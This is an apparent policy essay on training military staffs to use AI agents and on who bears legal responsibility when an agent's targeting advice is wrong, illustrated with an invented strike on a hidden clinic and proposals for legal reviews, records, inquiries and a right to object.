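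The fifth test would suit the Army's combat training centres, such as the one at Fort Polk. Maj. Robert Rose writes in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that the Army recently moved the centres under its Transformation and Training Command, which should make it easier to specify what data they collect. He wants developers to use the data to build better models. The centres could also record how many of an agent's errors each staff caught, which would show whether training was working.

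Like the register of agents, the full training standard should cover only work that contributes to estimates, orders or target files. Giving all 1.5 million GenAI.mil users the staff college's 48 hours of training would take 72 million hours, or about 36,000 years of full-time work. Someone who uses a chatbot to write job descriptions needs only the online course.

### What junior officers learn by drafting

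Agents first take over the work that headquarters give to their most junior officers. *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, an American University article by a reserve officer who led the CSIS study of agent-based staffs, presents this as a gain. Officers who no longer build slides and update estimates could spend the time asking "what if" questions about the plan. A Pentagon official similarly told DefenseScoop (2026) that GenAI.mil removes drudge work and leaves service members more time to train.

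One objection is that officers learn judgment by doing this work themselves. A lieutenant who works out when an enemy company could reach a ridge learns how roads, fuel and darkness affect movement in a way that reading a finished estimate would not teach. The American University article partly accepts this point, warning that people without training in AI and analysis tend to use models as a substitute for critical thinking. It recommends teaching officers how agents work and how to build them, but an officer could build agents very well and still have a poor sense of how long a company takes to move.

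Rose usefully suggests having agents make products that are slow to produce but easy to check, as long as this doesn't cut short the staff's own understanding of the battle. His example is a tool that an intelligence team in the 11th Airborne Division built to redraft the chart assigning drones and other sensors to tasks. A commander can change priorities in seconds, but moving every entry on the chart can take a team well over an hour. Little is lost by having software do this, because the thinking is already done.

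An estimate of what the enemy will do is different, because officers do much of their thinking while drafting it. Even the chart can teach beginners, who learn by moving the boxes that one drone can't watch two valleys. A sensible rule would have new officers make each product by hand until they can do it reliably, and one in every four after that, though the exact share matters less than setting one.

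Staffs that save time by using AI agents might not spend it on judgment. Headquarters that can produce three options in the time it used to take to produce one tend to ask for more options, and an officer who used to write one estimate may skim five instead. Commanders who want their staffs to ask "what if" will have to schedule time for it.

It is also uncertain how quickly skills fade. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites critics who warn that AI will leave people less skilled. The aircraft experiments can't test this because the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. A staff college could test it within a year by letting half of a class use agents for a term and then having everyone plan without them. Operational units could repeat the fifth test every six months. A staff that needed four hours to produce a usable order in January and six in July would have good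 reason to practise by hand more often.

### Commanders, operators and legal advisers

Analysts and planners who work with agents need all five skills. Commanders need to be able to find out in a few questions what a recommendation is based on: what the software left out, which sources are independent, and what the staff thought before it saw the agent's answer. They don't need to write an agent's tasks, and few will have time to open its sources. To test a commander, an inspector could give a briefing on a target confirmed by "two sources", one of which the agent itself had sought out, and allow five minutes. The commander passes by discovering this or by refusing to decide until someone has checked the sources.

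Senior officers' attitudes suggest that they might be least careful with AI that only gives advice. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, varying the features of the AI shown to each officer. They trusted it more when it had a nonlethal purpose, was more precise, stayed partly under human control and had international oversight. These preferences are reasonable, but the survey shows what officers say, not how they would act on a recommendation. A planning agent, like every agent at the river crossing, looks harmless because it fires nothing and a person approves its advice.

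Commanders also set the conditions everyone else works under. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, results will be bad even if no individual is biased. An analyst who passes every test will still approve bad summaries if the commander allows 20 seconds for each. Commanders' training should therefore include an exercise in which a subordinate asks for 20 more minutes to check a target when the timetable is already slipping.

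Legal advisers need more training in evidence than in software. A lawyer reviewing a strike should be able to trace each fact to its original source, see whether anyone looked for civilians, and tell whether the agent has passed a test for targeting or only for sorting messages. To test the lawyer, an inspector could provide the quarry file without the aid group's report. The lawyer couldn't be expected to guess that the report was missing, but should notice that nobody had searched for the quarry under its local name. Since some of the Pentagon's agents now give guidance on the law of armed conflict, the file should also contain one legal rule that the software has misquoted.

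## Who answers when an agent's advice is wrong?

A legal adviser who overlooks a gap in a file during an exercise fails a test, but if the same gap leads to a real strike on civilians, the commander who approved the strike is officially responsible. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where a force may use AI in reaching them.

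In the Army's usage, commanders are responsible for everything their unit does or fails to do. This nearly always makes them responsible for an agent's bad advice, and a superior can remove them for it without proving personal fault. A court, however, has to establish what the commander knew, should have known and did, and it may well find the commander not guilty.

### What the law asks before an attack

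The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no rules specific to AI. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts its basic duties as customary law. These duties apply to anyone who plans or decides on an attack, including staff officers.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Planners must also take feasible precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target.

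The law judges these decisions by what people could reasonably have expected at the time. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) explains that commanders must use the information they have and any more they could reasonably obtain. A headquarters attacking a planned target at a time of its choice has to be more certain than a patrol firing back in an ambush. An honest and reasonable mistake does not break these rules, even if many civilians die.

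An agent can affect which of these duties anyone considers. The proportionality rule applies only when planners expect to harm civilians. If an agent reports that a building is empty and the commander reasonably believes it, nobody weighs civilian lives against the military advantage. The protection of any civilians inside then depends on how well the staff verified the report.

Sari and Evans see two lawful ways for a commander to use an agent's advice on targets: rely on a system that can itself verify targets to the law's standard, or have staff review the system's output. They doubt that many systems could meet the standard, partly because AI has struggled with common sense. Their sources for this claim are from 2021 and 2022, and models have improved enormously since. Their other reason is that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.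 That reason still holds, because the answer depends on how much risk to civilians a state should accept, which a better model can't settle.

Human review slows targeting to human speed, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. But Sari and Evans consider a commander who attacks without either kind of assurance no better than someone flipping a coin. That judgment is too harsh if the agent is usually right, though the commander still needs some reason to think it is right about the particular target.

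The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* stated that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. They may use AI advice but should never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. Someone who attacks solely because the software advised it is acting as a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC also recommends slowing down at some points in planning to leave time for thought.

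The law relies on what is "reasonable", which can change with common practice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall as states accept less human judgment. If every headquarters approves targets in two minutes, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable commander would have taken twenty. Doctrine that requires specific checks could help keep the standard from falling, because a commander who skipped one would struggle to call the decision reasonable.

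### Command responsibility

The legal doctrine of "command responsibility" is narrower than the Army's general rule. It makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Courts developed it for cases such as a general whose troops murder prisoners.

How much the superior must have known depends on the court. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to convict on negligence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) quotes their view that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". General knowledge that language models sometimes leave things out would probably not meet that test. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, also covers military commanders who "should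 have known", but the United States has not joined it.

A bigger obstacle is that the rule requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An agent cannot form criminal intent, and an analyst who passes on its mistake in good faith commits no crime. The rule could still apply to a general who knew that a brigade was using its agent's lists as cover for unlawful attacks. It adds little in the case of a commander who approves a strike, because the duties of verification and proportionality already apply directly to that decision.

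### A strike approved in two minutes

In an invented case, a major tells a headquarters' targeting agent to ignore records more than five years old, after reading that outdated data had contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. That rule excludes a seven-year-old but still accurate record showing that a clinic uses the ground floor of a warehouse.

The agent omits the record and proposes the warehouse as a target, describing it as an arms store with "no known civilian presence". An analyst looks at recent imagery, sees trucks and passes the option on. The commander takes two minutes to approve a strike for the following evening, and the missile kills 14 people in the clinic.

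The major could have known that many buildings keep the same use for decades. A trial on 50 known schools and clinics would probably have exposed the fault. It is less clear that the major should have run one if no rule required it.

The clinic's record was reasonably available to the analyst if the screen showed that the agent had left out older records, because the analyst could then have looked them up in a few minutes. Without that notice, the analyst would have had to guess that the major's rule existed.

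Taking two minutes is not unlawful in itself. Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on other people's expertise instead of testing a system themselves. A commander who asked whether anyone had checked who used the building, and was credibly told yes, may have acted reasonably. But the strike was more than a day away, so a commander could not blame a lack of time for failing to ask.

The existing processes would reach these three people to very different degrees.

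| Process | What it requires | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| War-crimes trial | Intent to attack civilians, or knowledge that the harm would be excessive; some judges have accepted recklessness | Probably nobody |
| Military discipline | Neglect of a duty that the person knew or should have known about | The major or the analyst, if a rule required the trial or the check |
| Administrative action, such as a reprimand or removal | A superior's judgment that the person performed badly | All three, most easily the commander |
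| Compensation | In US practice, usually a discretionary payment without admission of fault | The government pays the families; none of the three does |

Doctrine matters most for discipline. US military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, and the duty can come from a regulation, an order or a unit's standing procedure. If no written rule requires the major to test a new setting, a prosecutor has little basis for a charge. The lack of a rule is also unfair to the analyst, who may lose a career for skipping a check that nobody had asked for.

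Past mistakes suggest that holding commanders responsible often leads to mild consequences, a weakness that predates AI agents and should not be blamed on them. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military took administrative action against 16 of its members and brought no criminal charges. A drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

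The administrative system has also lost capacity, so fewer people would be available to find out why nobody saw the clinic's record. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports an inspector general's warning that the Pentagon may not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption.

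The state is easier to hold responsible, in theory. Malik and colleagues explain that international law attributes the conduct of a state's armed forces to the state, whoever or whatever carried it out. But the families would still have to show that the strike broke the law and find somewhere to bring a claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states answer for harm done by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty. The same idea would suit the clinic's families, who need compensation whether or not the major was careless.

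### Is there a responsibility gap?

Annett (2026) writes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that faster tools do not make commanders less accountable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), states in the UN talks on conventional weapons have agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. That agreement prevents a government from blaming software for a weapon's mistakes, but it doesn't settle which person to blame.

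*The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends this position on philosophical grounds, using Robert Sparrow's well-known example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The paper argues that the commander had control and can deserve blame, because the killing would not have happened if the commander had not chosen to activate the weapon.

But people usually deserve blame only if they also knew, or should have known, what might go wrong. A nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug chose to give it, but we would normally blame whoever mislabelled it. In the clinic case, all three officers made a choice without which the strike might not have happened. The start-button argument shows that humans caused the deaths, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show whether an officer was careless or just unlucky.

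The opposing position goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because it is unfair to blame anyone for what a machine did when nobody could have controlled or predicted it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies this concern to decision support, where people and AI may share the work in ways that obscure who is responsible. Geairon (2026), writing on the ICRC's law blog, adds that these systems shape what decision-makers can foresee, compare and justify. Since the law judges commanders largely by what they could foresee, an agent that hides a danger may also reduce the commander's blame for it.

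The clinic case leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than it first seems, because the major could have found the fault, and the commander and the analyst could have asked better questions. Their excuses depend on one another, since the commander trusted the analyst, who trusted the agent, which followed the major's setting. Human staffs make mistakes this way too, but agents make the chain longer, and some of the people in it may have left the headquarters months earlier.

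Now suppose that the major had never added the setting, the agent had passed a demanding test, and the analyst had made every required check, but the model still dropped the record for a reason nobody can find. Then there probably is a gap in responsibility, and punishing someone just to fill it would be unjust. The government should pay the families and suspend the agent.

A third group would prevent most gaps in responsibility by giving duties to the people who buy, test and configure the software. Sari and Evans point out that human involvement includes the people who develop a system, assure it and train its users. They criticise Britain's JSP 936 for spending almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. Companies have no duty under the law of armed conflict to make their products compliant, so the Ministry of Defence has to tell them what it needs.

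This position fits the clinic case best, because the most useful check would have been the trial that nobody ran. The danger is that responsibility could be split among a dozen people, with no one holding enough of it to matter. Each duty therefore needs one named owner, and the commander must keep the full duty to verify the target.

Suppliers are harder to hold liable. US courts generally protect a military contractor from lawsuits over a design that the government approved, unless the contractor hid a danger it knew about. A contract could require the supplier to report known faults promptly, which would help more than a lawsuit years later.

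### Does advisory software need a legal review?

Before a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" enters service, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires many states to determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy, but only for weapons and weapon systems.

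Whether Article 36 covers an agent that only advises depends on the definition of "means". Buchan takes it to include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. By that definition, Israel's Lavender and Gospel need a review because they inform targeting, even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need one.

Sari and Evans conclude that advisory software is neither a means nor a method of attack, though they would see a reasonable case for calling it a method if its nominations went to weapons without another decision. They are interpreting the rule on choosing means and methods of *attack* that limit civilian harm. Article 36 instead refers to means and methods of *warfare*, which Buchan reads more broadly, so both views could be correct.

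States can review an agent without first settling which legal label it fits. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recommends asking instead whether international law regulates what the software does. The ICRC wants states to consider reviewing all AI that informs decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. Limiting reviews to those systems would keep the work manageable. As Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"*, criticisms of one military system do not always apply to another, and a tool that schedules truck repairs rarely needs legal review.

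A review that only approved or rejected advisory software would achieve little, because a person can always ignore the advice and almost any such agent could be used lawfully. The conditions attached to approval would matter more. For the targeting agent, a reviewer might require the screen to list omitted records.

Later changes are harder to handle. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as turning defensive cyber software into a tool that attacks the enemy's networks. Few engineers would have called the major's five-year rule material, because it was a single line in the settings, but it hid the clinic. The rule would be more likely to trigger a review under the ICRC's test, which is whether a modification alters the system's function or effects. Reviewers also need performance data that suppliers often hold, and the Lieber Institute notes that contracts and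 proprietary rights can prevent suppliers from sharing it.

The House committee's defense bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That could bring some advisory agents under American policy without any agreement about Article 36.

### Signatures, records and inquiries

A register would name each agent's owner. Doctrine should also require the owner to sign a form listing the agent's settings, such as the data it excludes and the weights it uses to rank options. A contractor could propose a change, but an officer would have to accept it. In the clinic case, the major would have had to state on the form what the new rule might hide.

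An outsider has to be able to reconstruct the decision from the record. Joseph Chapa told the September hearing that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce substantially different outputs, Military Times reports. Investigators therefore need the exact data the agent used, since the live database will have changed by the time they arrive. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers to be documented in a form that supports independent review.

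For the warehouse, the file would hold the agent's version and settings, the records it used and left out, what the screen showed, and which sources each person opened and when. Five years would be a sensible minimum for keeping it, because that is the usual time limit for prosecuting offences under US military law. The file would also protect an analyst who had done the job properly.

The headquarters that approved a strike should not investigate it alone. According to Gulf News, the three senators who asked for inquiries in September wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access and wanted more of the findings made public. Investigators would also need a technical expert who could rerun the agent on the saved data. The supplier should answer the investigators' questions but not write the conclusions.

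The US military separates learning from punishment after a serious aircraft crash. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that the military will not use their statements to discipline them, while a separate inquiry collects evidence for legal purposes. The same arrangement would let the major explain the five-year rule candidly, so that other headquarters could remove similar settings within days.

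Legislatures need a manageable amount of information. Malik and colleagues propose notifying an oversight committee within 72 hours of a decision to deploy an autonomous cyber weapon. They examined six democratic oversight systems and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, often because the laws that give committees access to secrets also bar them from information about particular operations. Malik and colleagues also want committees to question the people who reviewed the weapon, because a written notice can easily become a formality.

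For advisory agents, the duty to give notice could apply when a strike harms civilians and an agent's output was in the target file. A notice for every target would be useless in a campaign as fast as the one against Iran. The public could receive a yearly count of these cases, along with the type of fault found and what the force changed, but no secret sources or methods. The count should include cases where investigators could not tell whether AI had contributed, and there could be many of these at first.

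### Objecting without penalty

Staff would stop some of these mistakes before they reached an inquiry if they felt free to do so. The Biden administration's guidance on AI in national security included whistleblower mechanisms and evaluations by an independent reviewing authority, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. President Trump's memorandum rescinded that guidance in June. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the memorandum has no comparable framework for protecting rights.

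Federal law protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. That doesn't help an analyst who thinks an estimate rests on weak evidence, because there is no wrongdoing to report yet. Doctrine could let any analyst or legal adviser put a target on hold by giving a one-line written reason. Only the commander could lift the hold, and would also have to give a written reason.

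Officers will also notice whom their superiors blame. If wrongly rejecting an agent's advice ends a career, while wrongly accepting it counts as bad luck, most officers will accept it. Inspectors should therefore examine accepted advice as closely as rejected advice, and performance reports should not count a reasonable decision to hold as a delay.
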